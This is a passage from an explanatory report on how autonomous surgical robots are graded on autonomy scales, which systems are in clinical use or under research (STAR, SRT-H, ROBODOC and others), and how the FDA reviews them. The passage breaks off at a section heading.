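Jorba-Garcia and colleagues put such robots at level 2 on Yang's scale for dental implant drilling, because the robot carries out a predefined task under continuous supervision. Six of the ten systems they list are at level 2. Only one of those six, the Chinese-made Yakebot, also moves to the drilling site by itself.

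Lee and colleagues put the bone mill TSolution One at level 3 on their LASR scale. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026), a proposal by surgeons for governing artificial intelligence in operating theatres, puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 on a six-level scale.

The difference between level 2 and level 4 comes from counting different functions. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that the bone mill follows a program and that a surgeon validates the plan, but they still give it a high level because the machine, not the surgeon, removes the tissue. Jorba-Garcia and colleagues give more weight to the decisions the dentist has already made. Both groups would probably agree on all four functions in the table above.

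The lower number fits Yang's definitions better. The robot already executes the task at level 2 on that scale, so executing it is not enough for level 4, which requires the robot to make medical decisions. Gumbs and colleagues are closer to Haidegger's level 4, which allows for a human-approved plan, but the fit is imperfect because that level also requires the robot to carry out the complete procedure.

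The level 3 rating has a different cause, which is disagreement over whether the software or the surgeon makes TSolution One's plan. Lee and colleagues credit the software. If they had credited the surgeon, the robot would fit LASR level 2, which covers preprogrammed actions. The bone-shaping robot got half a point for generating options because of the same uncertainty.

Definitions also change as later authors repeat them. Petrella and Rizzo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, report the LASR finding that 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots were at level 1 and 6% at level 3. They describe a level 3 robot as one that performs entire tasks, such as suturing and tissue manipulation, while a surgeon oversees it. Lee and colleagues defined a level 3 robot as one that proposes plans for the surgeon to choose from or revise. The level 3 robot named above mills bone.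 A reader who knew only the later description could conclude that robots that suture by themselves are already on the market.

Laser eye surgery is a useful test case because it is routine and few people think of it as robotic. As Gumbs and colleagues describe it, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. One laser then cuts a flap in the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and another removes a thin layer of tissue beneath it to correct the patient's sight. The lasers run a programmed sequence while the surgeon supervises.

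Scored function by function, the lasers resemble the bone mill. The surgeon selects the treatment, the machine executes it, and both monitor it. Software may help generate the treatment pattern. Yang's scale places both the lasers and the bone mill at level 2.

The higher number seems more natural if the rating covers only the seconds in which the lasers fire, when the machine does everything to the tissue. Over the whole operation, though, the surgeon decides whether the patient is suitable, positions the eye and lifts the flap between the two laser steps. Similarly, in a knee replacement the surgeon opens the joint beforehand and fits the implant afterwards. Gumbs and colleagues write of a level 4 "action on tissue", which suggests they are rating the step and not the operation.

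This choice of unit cannot explain the whole gap, because Jorba-Garcia and colleagues also rate a single task and still arrive at level 2. It does explain why Gumbs and colleagues give their highest rating, level 5 "in all but name", to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. They chose that level because these devices sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved, and for the single task of correcting a heartbeat, the devices perform all four functions. But Yang and colleagues reserved level 5 for a robot that could perform an entire operation, which a pacemaker cannot do.

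### Autonomy and risk

The main objection to using levels in regulation is that they do not measure risk, even when everyone agrees on the level. Device standards treat risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and severity depends mostly on the procedure. A level 0 instrument used beside the aorta can kill a patient, whereas a level 2 dental robot is more likely to damage a tooth or a nerve.

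Chinzei points out that a fault that is harmless outside the body can be fatal inside it, and that an anaesthetised patient cannot pull away. His group's standard therefore applies to machines whose instruments enter the body, however autonomous they are. It covers the da Vinci, which the surgeon fully controls. It excludes robotic radiosurgery because the radiation passes through the skin without an incision, even though Gumbs and colleagues cite radiosurgery as an example of high autonomy. Radiotherapy equipment has its own safety standard.

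The US record also supports the objection. The robots that Lee and colleagues counted ranged from LASR level 1 to level 3, but all were in class II. The comparison is limited because none of them acted without a surgeon's approval or supervision. A level 4 or 5 robot might well be put in a different class.

Autonomy can make harm more or less likely. IEC lists faster reactions, more consistent procedures and lower overall risk among the reasons for adding it. The working group also warns manufacturers that airlines have often added autonomy to control risk, yet in numerous cases the added autonomy contributed substantially to a fatal accident.

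For devices with a higher degree of autonomy, IEC directs manufacturers to consider:

- whether the operator understands what the device is doing;
- how quickly the operator can react;
- what the operator can see, hear or feel;
- whether the operator can detect a malfunction.

IEC thus uses the degree of autonomy as one input to the risk analysis of a particular device with a particular intended use. Its radiotherapy example includes a separate risk analysis for each degree of autonomy, so the procedure stays the same and only the division of work changes. A degree or level is most informative in this kind of comparison. Levels are little help in judging whether a heart operation at one level is safer than a dental implant at another.

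Researchers who still use levels accept part of the objection. Nagy and Haidegger added their scales for the difficulty of the task and the surroundings for this reason, following a framework for unmanned vehicles and other robots from a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These scales bring the description closer to risk, but they measure difficulty rather than harm. Grade 3 for surroundings, for instance, includes both a realistic model and rigid tissue in a living patient, so a robot drilling into a plastic jaw could receive the same scores on all three scales as one drilling into a person's jaw.

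Nagy and Haidegger's better argument for levels is that a level indicates who must deal with an adverse event, and so what a manufacturer needs to test. At level 2 on Haidegger's scale, the surgeon must recognise and resolve the event, which makes the surgeon's attention part of the safety case. From level 3 upwards, the robot must recognise the event and either handle it or ask the surgeon to take over. Nagy and Haidegger therefore consider the robot's reaction time important, and perhaps crucial, at those levels. The severity of the possible harm would then determine how demanding the tests should be.

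Gumbs and colleagues want every device in the operating theatre to have a declared and validated level of autonomy. The declaration would need to name the scale, the task and the person who approves the plan. Otherwise, one manufacturer could declare a bone-cutting robot at level 2 and another could put much the same machine at level 4.

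## What robots in use and in experiments decide for themselves

Few of the robots that surgeons use on patients choose anything for themselves, whichever scale is used to grade them. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from device databases to find the 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. On their LASR scale, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2, and three at level 3, and none was higher.

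The FDA first cleared two of the three level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015. Lee and colleagues found no new level 3 robot in the eight years after that, although manufacturers introduced new level 2 robots from 2017 onwards.

Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical data accompanying their clearance. Such data were more common for the more autonomous robots, with all three at level 3 and three of the four at level 2 having them, against 13 of the 42 at level 1. These numbers are small, though, and one researcher screened all the records by hand, so a second reader might have added or dropped a robot.

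### Robots already in use on patients

The four level 2 robots have little in common apart from their grade:

- **Senhance**, for keyhole surgery, moves the camera automatically and identifies anatomical structures in the picture. The surgeon moves the instruments.
- **CorPath GRX** threads wires and catheters through blood vessels. The doctor steers with a joystick and can call on a set of automated movements for help with navigation.
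- **TMINI** is a hand-held tool for knee replacement. The surgeon holds it, and its motors compensate for movements of the hand so that it keeps to a plan made from a CT scan.
- **AquaBeam** removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon draws up a treatment map from camera and ultrasound images, and the robot then directs the jet.

AquaBeam probably comes closest to the popular idea of an autonomous surgeon, because it destroys soft tissue inside a patient without anyone steering it. But it does not decide which tissue to destroy. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, describes it as carrying out a surgeon's plan within a tightly limited procedure.

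Lee and colleagues classify three robots as level 3 for planning as well as acting. One is TSolution One, which mills bone after the surgeon approves its plan.

Mona Lisa 2.0, a robot made by Biobot, helps urologists take samples from the prostate to look for cancer. The software proposes where the needle should go, and the urologist can change the proposal before any needle enters the patient. The robot then positions a needle guide and a stopper that limits how deep the needle goes. It pivots so that the urologist can take several samples through the same channel.

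ARTAS iX, made by Venus Concept, harvests hair follicles for transplanting. It tracks each follicle, adjusts for the patient's movements and lines up its instrument at the angle its software calculates is best. This decision differs from the other two because the right angle depends on where the scalp is at that moment, so a surgeon can approve the harvest in advance but not the exact movement for each follicle. A badly judged angle would spoil a graft, which is less serious than damaging an organ.

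Venus Concept advertises that ARTAS iX uses machine learning to pick up new patterns, but the FDA's summary documents do not mention machine learning. Lee and colleagues found the same mismatch for two other robots. A manufacturer's website and the regulator's files may therefore give different accounts of what a robot decides.

The FDA has cleared more robots since Lee and colleagues finished their search in December 2023, including a version of Moon Surgical's Maestro that moves the camera (510(k) number K242323) and the bone-milling arm CUVIS-joint. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* argues that moving the camera to keep the right tissue in view is a natural first job for an autonomous system, because it relieves the surgeon of routine work without replacing surgical judgement.

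A heart robot used in China needs the surgeon's approval for each small step. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) describes how Wang Yan, a professor at a hospital in Xiamen, used it from a console outside the operating room to repair a leaking valve in a 74-year-old's beating heart. The robot pauses the instrument every 3 to 5 millimetres until the surgeon confirms the next move. It also sounds an alarm or shuts down if the instrument passes a preset boundary. The hospital had performed 29 robotic procedures since 2023. Wang calls the system a precision tool, not an autonomous one, because it cannot make independent decisions or respond to emergencies.

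### Stitching live bowel

Bone keeps its shape while a robot cuts it, but bowel stretches, slides and moves with each breath, so a plan made before the operation soon stops matching the bowel. The STAR project, which began at Children's National in Washington, was the first to have a robot plan and place stitches in the soft tissue of a live animal.

STAR's first live operations, in 2016, were open surgery on four pigs. The team held the bowel steady outside the body, and the robot found the cut edges using fluorescent markers, calculated a line of stitches and sewed them one at a time under supervision. All four pigs survived without complications, according to Children's National's *Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible*. The stitches were more evenly spaced than those of experienced surgeons, and the joins withstood higher pressure before leaking. However,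 the fastest robotic operation took 35 minutes, compared with eight for a surgeon working by hand. Physics Today's *Surgical robot performs first autonomous procedure* (2016) reports that STAR worked fully autonomously only about 60% of the time.

A later version operated through keyhole incisions, with the bowel inside the body. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, describe a division of work in which the robot proposes and a person approves:

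1. A surgeon cuts the bowel, hangs the two ends in position with temporary stitches and places fluorescent markers at the corners.
2. The software follows the markers until breathing pauses, takes a three-dimensional picture and works out two plans. One has a stitch every 3 mm, and the other adds stitches at the corners to prevent leaks.
3. The operator chooses a plan.
4. The robot places a stitch, waits for a human assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
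5. The robot takes another picture. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, it prompts the operator to start and approve a new plan. Otherwise it suggests keeping the old one.

STAR placed 83% of its 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. The spacing of its stitches varied by 26%, compared with 45% for surgeons using ordinary keyhole instruments and 41% for surgeons using a da Vinci. STAR took 55 minutes on average, while the surgeons took 51 with ordinary instruments and 32 with the da Vinci.

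Saeidi and colleagues also report that STAR needed fewer needle corrections per stitch than the surgeons did. This comparison slightly favors the robot, because a correction counts the same whether or not it required outside help. Surgeons noticed and pulled out their own misplaced needles, but when STAR misplaced one, a human operator had to interrupt the robot and adjust its position by up to 6 mm.

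The team then operated on four live pigs and, for safety, gave the robot less freedom than in the bench tests. The operator fine-tuned the starting position and approved each firing of the needle, and the software offered fewer plans. Even so, 29 of the 86 stitches needed manual adjustment, so the robot got 66% right at the first attempt. The causes included three problems that had not occurred on the artificial bowel: swollen tissue that did not fit in the tool's jaw, a tool that bent under load, and gas leaking from the abdomen.

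The pigs survived the planned week, and their joins healed much like that of the one pig a surgeon had sewn by hand. The surgeon took 26 minutes, and STAR took 62 on average. The live experiment shows that the robot can make a join that heals, but a single hand-sewn animal is too small a comparison to show that it sews more evenly than surgeons. The evidence for that comes from bench tests.

### Clipping and cutting around the gallbladder

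STAR's engineers wrote the rules by which it planned its stitches. Kim and colleagues instead trained a policy, SRT-H, which clipped and cut the tubes of eight pig gallbladders without intervention. Nobody approved a plan for these procedures, because the software could show only its next instruction to itself.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training data, lists the 17 tasks that make up the run. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, returning to its starting position after each of these four actions, and does the same on the right tube. The left tube is usually the bile duct from the gallbladder and the right one usually the artery, but the tasks are defined by side, so the robot does not have to work out which tube is which.

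In a real operation, much of the surgeon's job is identifying the duct and the artery, which means clearing away tissue until both are plainly visible before clipping either. For the training data, people did this clearing beforehand. They also left out about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. A third robotic arm held the tissue nearly upright and still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking. If the team prepared the eight test organs in the same way, the result applies to gallbladders with ordinary anatomy that someone has already dissected and fixed in place.

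ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports, despite its title, that SRT-H could request a tool change but a person had to reload the clips and swap the instruments during the tests. "Without human intervention" therefore refers to the movements of the arms. The robot also relied on wrist-mounted cameras that are too bulky to pass through keyhole incisions. The software recovered from its own missed grasps and misplaced clips, which older systems could seldom do, but eight successes are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate.

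Other groups are working on the steps that SRT-H leaves out. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that dissects the gallbladder on pig livers removed from the body. The software finds the organ's boundary in the camera image and keeps updating it as the tissue deforms. One arm grasps the gallbladder and pulls it taut while the other cuts. The system improved the precision and consistency of the dissection.

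### Learned policies in live animals

Moving such software from dead tissue to a live animal adds breathing, bleeding and the risk of harm. One way to limit the risk is to start with tasks that help a surgeon. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) trained a policy by trial and error in a simulator and transferred it directly to a real surgical robot. In 2025 CUHK announced that the robot had performed three tasks in a live animal: holding tissue out of the way, picking up gauze and clipping a blood vessel. The robot used only the camera image, without markers or additional sensors. The announcement does not include a success rate. The team sees the system as a third hand for the surgeon. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* explores the same role, so far on models, with a robot that lifts the liver and holds tissue while a surgeon dissects.

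In September 2026, Yee and colleagues went further by letting a learned policy cut living tissue with an electric current, which they believe had not been done before. Earlier policies mostly learned from people operating a robot. Yee and colleagues instead clipped small sensors to the shafts of a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded the surgeon removing the appendix from four live rabbits. After discarding faulty recordings, they had 849 demonstrations totalling 135 minutes. Each appendix can be cut off only once, so the policy learned from at most four real cuts, and nearly all the demonstrations were rehearsals with the current switched off.

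Before testing on a live animal, Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of the software in a simulator. As they let more of the image-processing network adapt to the surgical recordings, its predictions matched the surgeon's recorded movements more closely, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Because closer imitation did not make the software safer, they chose the version that completed the most simulated approaches safely, 13 out of 16.

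In the simulator, the chosen version completed 81% of the approaches when given the correct phase, but 25% when software trained on video of the demonstrations had to recognise the phase. Because of this weakness, the surgeon set each phase during the later live operations.

Firing the current was the most dangerous decision, and the policy could not carry it out alone. Its request had to pass five gates:

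- The signal to fire had to exceed a set threshold.
- The policy had to make the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed.
- The system had to be armed.
- An interlock under the operator's control had to allow it.

The first three gates block stray or badly timed signals from the software. The operator can use the interlock only to prevent a cut, not to trigger one.

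The team operated on four new rabbits in one day, with one attempt on each. The surgeon placed the instruments, compared their positions with the range in the demonstrations and handed control to the policy. In three rabbits the policy went from the first approach to the final cut in 34, 17 and 15 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In two of these, two of the six position readings at the hand-over were outside the range of the demonstrations, but the policy still reached the final cut. The current was on for 10.8 seconds in total, always with the jaws closed. While the policy was in control, the instruments moved no more than 0.84 mm from the point where they entered the body, against a limit of 5 mm. The day's log also shows movements beyond the limit, all of them while a person was operating the robot.

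In the fourth rabbit, the robot stopped at the hand-over, so the policy never moved the instruments. All four animals survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality. The policy performed well whenever it had control, but it had control for just over a minute in total, on healthy rabbits, with a surgeon choosing when to start each phase.

The Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot made a larger claim. It announced that its Toumai robot, running an AI model called Neuron, had operated on the bile ducts of a 30-kilogram pig on 24 December 2025. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* and Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) both present the operation as free of human help. But tech360.tv reports that the robot completed 88% of the surgical steps on its own, which leaves 12%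 for people. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing which steps people performed. A robot that needs a person to identify the bile duct is much less autonomous than one that needs a person only to change its instruments. The account also comes from the robot's maker and covers only one animal.

### Asking before each cut

Some researchers deliberately avoid learned policies like SRT-H. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) point out that such policies depend on detecting and correcting mistakes. That works for a missed grasp, but a surgeon who cuts into a tumour often learns of it only when a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later, and by then cancer cells may have spread.

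One experimental robot removes tumours from model kidneys made of hydrogel. A depth camera records the exposed surface, and a neural network trained on thousands of simulated states of that particular kidney infers where the tumour lies underneath. Conventional software, rather than machine learning, then plans a cut that should leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. A human supervisor looks at the plan on a screen and approves it or orders a new one. The robot makes the cut, takes another picture and plans again.

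In eight operations, the robot made 77 cuts and never cut into a tumour. The thickness of the healthy margin was off by an average of 1.6 mm. The robot cuts at 2 mm per second, so a supervisor who sees it heading for the tumour has about three seconds before it crosses the margin. A person also switches the electric cutter on by hand, and an assistant can unplug its power cable.

A robotic catheter for the bile and pancreatic ducts requires the operator's approval at a different point. The operator has to get the catheter through the papilla, a small opening in the wall of the gut. This takes hundreds of procedures to learn, and repeated attempts can inflame the pancreas. *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) describes a system in which the operator selects the target and starts the routine. The robot then lines up the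 tip and inserts it while the operator watches and can override. Once the catheter is inside the duct, the operator steers again. The operator's choice of target matters because the software missed about a quarter of the papillae in test images, and about a fifth of its detections were wrong.

### The gap between the operating theatre and the laboratory

The robots that mill bone, drill jaws or wash away prostate tissue in patients remove only what a surgeon or dentist chose beforehand. The experimental robots work on organs that move and change shape, and they make some of their choices during the procedure, based on camera images. None of the experiments described here involved a human patient.

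Part of the gap comes from equipment. SRT-H needs smaller cameras and a way to reload clips by itself. STAR's markers would be difficult to get approved for long-term implantation, so Saeidi and colleagues have been training software to find the edges of the bowel without them. STAR also lacks a sensor to detect whether both layers of bowel are in the jaw before the needle fires, which is one reason a person has to check. Engineers can probably solve these problems one by one.

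The robots have made fewer of their own decisions as tests became more realistic. STAR chose more for itself on artificial bowel than in live pigs, where a person approved every firing of the needle. Yee and colleagues designed their software to recognise the phases of the operation but ended up having a surgeon press keys. SRT-H, which needed the least help with its decisions, worked on organs removed from the body. Bench results therefore poorly predict how much a robot will decide in a patient.

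Forecasts of timing have not been accurate either. In 2016 Peter Kim, a surgeon on the STAR project, said that with the right partner some or all of the technology could be in clinical use within two years. Axel Krieger, the project's technical lead at the time, is now the senior author of the paper on the tumour robot. In September 2026 that robot was operating on hydrogel kidneys, with a person approving each cut.

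## How the FDA reviews a surgical robot and what autonomy changes

In most US reviews of surgical robots, the manufacturer names a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, and FDA reviewers decide whether the new robot is similar enough to it. No step measures autonomy, which affects the outcome only when it changes what the device is for, how it works or how much harm it could do.

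### The test of substantial equivalence

The test appears in FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper that the agency wrote for a public workshop. With the routes for devices that fail it, a review runs like this:

1. **Intended use.** The manufacturer states what the device is for.
2. **Predicate.** Reviewers check that the new device and its predicate have the same intended use. If they do not, the 510(k) fails.
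3. **Technology.** Reviewers compare how the two devices work. They can accept differences, but not ones that raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".
4. **Performance.** The manufacturer shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
5. **Other routes.** A device that fails the test can still go through De Novo classification or PMA, depending on its risk. A separate exemption covers devices for conditions that affect fewer than 8,000 people a year in the United States.

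Autonomy causes most difficulty at the third step. If a manufacturer fits a stronger motor to a teleoperated arm, reviewers will ask whether the instrument still goes where the surgeon's hand sends it, as they did for the predicate. If the manufacturer adds software that decides where the instrument goes, reviewers also have to ask whether it picks the right place, a question that didn't arise for the predicate.

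Intended use has been an easier requirement to meet, because the FDA has accepted broad statements for surgical robots. It treated the early robots as surgical tools, so manufacturers had to show that the robots could grasp, cut, dissect and hold back tissue, and stop bleeding. They demonstrated this on representative procedures and received clearance for whole fields, such as gynaecological keyhole surgery. The FDA has generally treated a new, more specific use as part of the broader use already cleared, although manufacturers typically supply extra data.

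Testing a robot on representative procedures makes sense when a surgeon controls it, because the surgeon knows how each operation should go. A robot that chooses its own actions needs some of that knowledge itself, so success in removing gallbladders would be weak evidence that it could safely remove a uterus.

De Novo decisions can impose more specific requirements. In February 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request for MIRA, a miniature robot for bowel surgery that a surgeon controls from a console. The special controls, which Innolitics reproduces, require the manufacturer to test every surgical task in the intended use on animals and examine the affected organs for immediate and long-term damage. The manufacturer must also maintain a training programme that covers emergencies.

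### How a camera holder set the precedent

The AESOP camera arm attached to the operating table and moved in response to spoken commands or a foot pedal. The FDA found the earliest robots equivalent to laparoscope holders, which hold the camera during keyhole surgery. That decision put them in class II, under the regulation "Endoscope and accessories". Lee and colleagues describe AESOP's 1993 clearance as the precedent for the robots that followed.

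In 1997 the FDA cleared Intuitive's Monarch, which had a camera arm and two more arms carrying wristed instruments that the surgeon moved from a console. The da Vinci followed in 2000. These robots could do more harm than earlier robots that only held a camera, because a fault in an instrument arm may tear an artery rather than just spoil the surgeon's view. The FDA nevertheless kept them in class II under the endoscope regulation.

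Lee and colleagues use the term "predicate creep" for repeated changes in technology from one 510(k) clearance to the next, which may end in the sudden arrival of a highly complex device. Each comparison between a new device and its predecessor can be reasonable even if the last device has little in common with the first. Whether this is dangerous depends on how much new evidence the FDA requires for each clearance. The FDA cleared most of the robots in their review without accompanying clinical data.

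The FDA's vocabulary also reflects the idea of the robot as a tool. In 2015 the agency explained that it says "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because the standard definition of a robot requires a degree of autonomy, and no marketed device performed keyhole surgery autonomously. The agency still gives similar reasoning on its page for patients. As Lee and colleagues point out, this view makes the surgeon entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure.

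The FDA describes bone-milling robots differently. Its product code OJP, the category for ROBODOC, covers "execution of surgical movements with robotically controlled end effectors under user supervision". An end effector is the working tip of the arm. The FDA thus acknowledges that a machine can carry out surgical movements while the user only supervises, though this does not strictly contradict the 2015 explanation, which concerned keyhole surgery.

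### ROBODOC and TSolution One

ROBODOC, the forerunner of TSolution One, mills a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant. The veterinary surgeon Howard Paul and the orthopaedic surgeon William Bargar created it from an industrial robot. On 9 October 1992, the FDA approved an investigational device exemption, which allows tests of an unapproved device on patients (FDA, 1993). Four weeks later, surgeons in Sacramento operated on the first patient, a 64-year-old man with osteoarthritis.

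The FDA required premarket approval (PMA) for ROBODOC because no equivalent device was on the market, according to *ROBODOC advances* (2011) on the robotics blog Surgrob. The manufacturer, Integrated Surgical Systems, ran its first US trial from 1994 to 1996. Before each operation, surgeons had to put metal pins in the patient's thigh bone so that the robot could align the surgical plan with the bone.

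Integrated Surgical Systems then delayed its own application. Its *Form 10-KSB* (1999), an annual report to investors, explains that the company wanted to include a new method of alignment without pins, which it believed would improve its chances with the FDA. European hospitals were already using the company's robot, ROBODOC. In May 2001 there were 33 ROBODOC systems in Europe and one in the United States.

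By that time the company was trying to leave the PMA route. It began a second US trial in December 2000, and Integrated Surgical Systems' *Form 10-KSB* (2001) describes a plan to use the results to support a request to move ROBODOC from class III to class II. The company also had to use the trial to answer questions the FDA had raised about the first one, according to its *Form 10-KSB* (2007). The FDA decided to allow a 510(k) in 2002, according to Surgrob.

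The company could not take advantage of it for years. It lost its liability insurance in June 2004 because it could not pay the premiums, and it dismissed all its employees a year later. By the end of 2005, the trial had enrolled 109 of the planned 188 patients. The company obtained new insurance in September 2006 and restarted the trial. A buyer, Curexo, later put in $12 million to finish the work.

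The FDA received the 510(k) on 17 September 2007 and cleared the robot on 6 August 2008 (RegDataLab, *510(k) K072629*). The review took 324 days, but clearance came nearly 16 years after ROBODOC was first used on a patient. By then surgeons around the world had used it in more than 24,000 joint replacements, according to the company announcement in Surgrob's *The FDA clearance of the ROBODOC system* (2008). Autonomy explains only part of the delay. The FDA required a PMA because the robot had no predicate, but the company also chose to redesign the alignment method and then ran out of money.

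The terms of the clearance appear in Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008). The company named three predicates:

- a CT-guided arm called the Tactile Guidance System;
- Neuromate, the company's own arm for positioning tools in brain surgery;
- the da Vinci.

The company compared the four machines on six features, such as whether they use a CT scan and whether a surgical plan exists before the operation. The da Vinci differed from ROBODOC on three of the six. The comparison did not cover whether a surgeon's hand moves the cutting tool. The closest feature was the source of the arm's instructions. All four machines were listed as driven by control software and hardware, even though the da Vinci copies a surgeon's hand and ROBODOC mills bone by itself.

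The intended use statement also made the difference harder to see. It described the robotic tool as "under the direction of the surgeon", as TSolution One's statement later did, and elsewhere the summary refers to the surgeon's "direct control". The clearance covered only first-time hip replacements guided by rigid anatomy.

ROBODOC's test results were stronger evidence than the comparison of its features with those of its predicates. On human cadavers, it cut the thigh bone more accurately than surgeons did by hand. In a study of 20 greyhounds, many of the bones that surgeons prepared by hand were fractured or cut through, but none that the robot prepared were. In both US trials, ROBODOC patients had hip scores equivalent to those of patients whose surgeons worked by hand. Although one of ROBODOC's predicates was a teleoperated machine, predicate creep did not let it reach the market without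 clinical evidence.

Surgrob attributes the change of route to the FDA gradually shifting its attention from the robot's technology to the results of the surgery. The two trials fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that ROBODOC had no predicate in 1992 and had several by 2007.

The process is much easier with a close predicate. When THINK Surgical wanted to add knee replacement to TSolution One in 2019, it used its own hip robot as the predicate. Both had the same kind of arm, planning software and stop button. In the submission, which Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* reproduces, the company argued that operating on a different joint "does not raise any new types of safety and effectiveness questions". The FDA had already accepted that a robot could mill bone to an approved plan, so THINK Surgical did not have to make that case again.

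The FDA took 139 days to clear the knee version, going by the dates in RegDataLab's *510(k) K191369*. Most of the work came before the review, in a trial of 115 patients at six US sites. In 13% of the patients, the leg was more than three degrees from the planned alignment, compared with 32% in a published review of 1,376 conventional operations. No patient had any of the seven complications the trial used to measure safety.

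The trial had no control group of its own, so some of the improvement may be due to differences between its patients and surgeons and those in the older studies. THINK Surgical designed the trial to show that the robot could halve the rate of poor alignment. The observed reduction was 59%, but the company claimed high probability only for a reduction of about 37%.

### The FDA's position in August 2026

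In a presentation on 4 August 2026, Agler described the FDA's approach as risk-based regulation. The agency has no separate route for autonomous devices, and Agler did not give a level of autonomy at which a device changes class. Adding an autonomous function introduces new risks, which the manufacturer has to reduce to an acceptable level. Depending on the function, that may require laboratory, animal or clinical studies, validation of the algorithm, or human factors testing, which examines how people use the device.

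Agler warns that added autonomy may move a class II device to PMA, but does not specify what would cause the move. The surgical examples in the presentation give only a lower bound on the autonomy required. Moon Surgical's Maestro recognises instruments in the camera image and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. A feature of Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide marks the point on the screen where an instrument went out of view. Neither decides to cut or sew.

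Before committing to a design, manufacturers can send the FDA questions in a Pre-Submission and receive written feedback within 70 days. A more intensive programme, which gives a manufacturer a single adviser throughout development, opened to all types of device on 1 July 2026. Agler argues that asking early avoids expensive late redesigns. That is sensible advice, but it also means that a manufacturer cannot work out the regulatory route from published rules alone.

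### A hypothetical case: adding autonomous suturing

Suppose a manufacturer has clearance for a teleoperated robot and wants to add software that sews bowel. In one possible design, the software proposes each stitch and the robot waits for the surgeon's approval before firing the needle. In another, a learned policy chooses and places the stitches while the surgeon watches and can stop the robot. Either modification needs a new FDA decision.

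**Is the intended use the same?** The statement for the da Vinci Xi already lists suturing, so a manufacturer with similar wording could argue that the intended use has not changed. The statement also describes a system that assists in "the accurate control" of instruments and is for use by trained physicians. A robot that waits for approval of each stitch arguably fits this description. With the learned policy, however, the surgeon no longer controls the needle, and reviewers could reasonably conclude that the intended use has changed. The ROBODOC decision does not resolve this question, because that robot followed a plan the surgeon had made in advance.

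**Is there a suitable predicate?** None of the robots in Lee and colleagues' review both sews soft tissue and chooses where the stitches go. The manufacturer's own robot sews the same tissue but makes no decisions. TSolution One carries out a plan by itself, but on rigid bone, and Maestro autonomously moves a camera. The manufacturer would probably name its own robot as the predicate and try to show that the new software is an acceptable difference.

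**Does the software raise different questions?** Requiring the surgeon's approval helps the manufacturer most at this step. If the software proposes a stitch in the wrong place and the surgeon rejects it, the patient is unharmed. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the surgeon still decides where every stitch goes, as with the older robot. Reviewers may still want proof that surgeons notice bad suggestions. Agler lists automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too readily, among the risks of autonomy.

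The same argument is hard to make for the learned policy. It could put a needle through the wrong tissue before the surgeon reacts, another risk Agler identifies, and it might fail to adapt to unusual anatomy. Neither problem arises with a robot that only copies a surgeon's hand. The learned policy's 510(k) would probably fail at this point, whereas the robot that waits for approval would have a fair chance of passing.

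The choice between De Novo and PMA for the learned policy depends on whether special controls could keep the risk moderate. AquaBeam is an encouraging precedent for De Novo, because the FDA granted it that classification in 2017 even though it removes prostate tissue without anyone steering the jet. However, AquaBeam's surgeon draws the treatment map first. A learned policy would choose its stitches during the operation, and a leaking bowel join can kill the patient. The FDA could choose either route, and a Pre-Submission would be the cheapest way to find out which.

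### The cost of the stricter route

Yang and colleagues warned in 2017 that PMA could become a barrier to more autonomous robots. They cited averages of $31 million and 10 months to bring a device to market through 510(k), compared with $94 million and 54 months through PMA. Other authors have repeated the concern about cost, and Lee and colleagues add that small companies and surgical specialties with small markets would suffer most.

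The 10-month and 54-month figures are old. They come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), a survey of 204 device companies. They are also not comparable, because the 10 months run from the first filing to clearance, while the 54 months run from the company's first contact with the FDA. Among companies that had discussed a clinical study with the agency before filing, a 510(k) took 31 months from first contact. That is the better comparison for an autonomous robot, which would probably need a clinical study on either route, and it reduces the gap from 44 months to 23.

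Device-industry and venture-capital associations supported the survey, and Makower and colleagues used it to argue that the FDA was too slow. The FDA questioned the survey's method in a July 2011 letter to Congressman Henry Waxman, cited in a document on the Senate HELP Committee's website.

*FDA Product Code NAY*, a summary of clearances for computer-controlled surgical instrument systems, counts 44 since 2021 and gives an average of 115 days for the review alone. No matching figure exists for PMA, because none of the surgical robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed took that route. Any figure for an autonomous robot's PMA is therefore a guess based on other kinds of device.

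### Competing proposals

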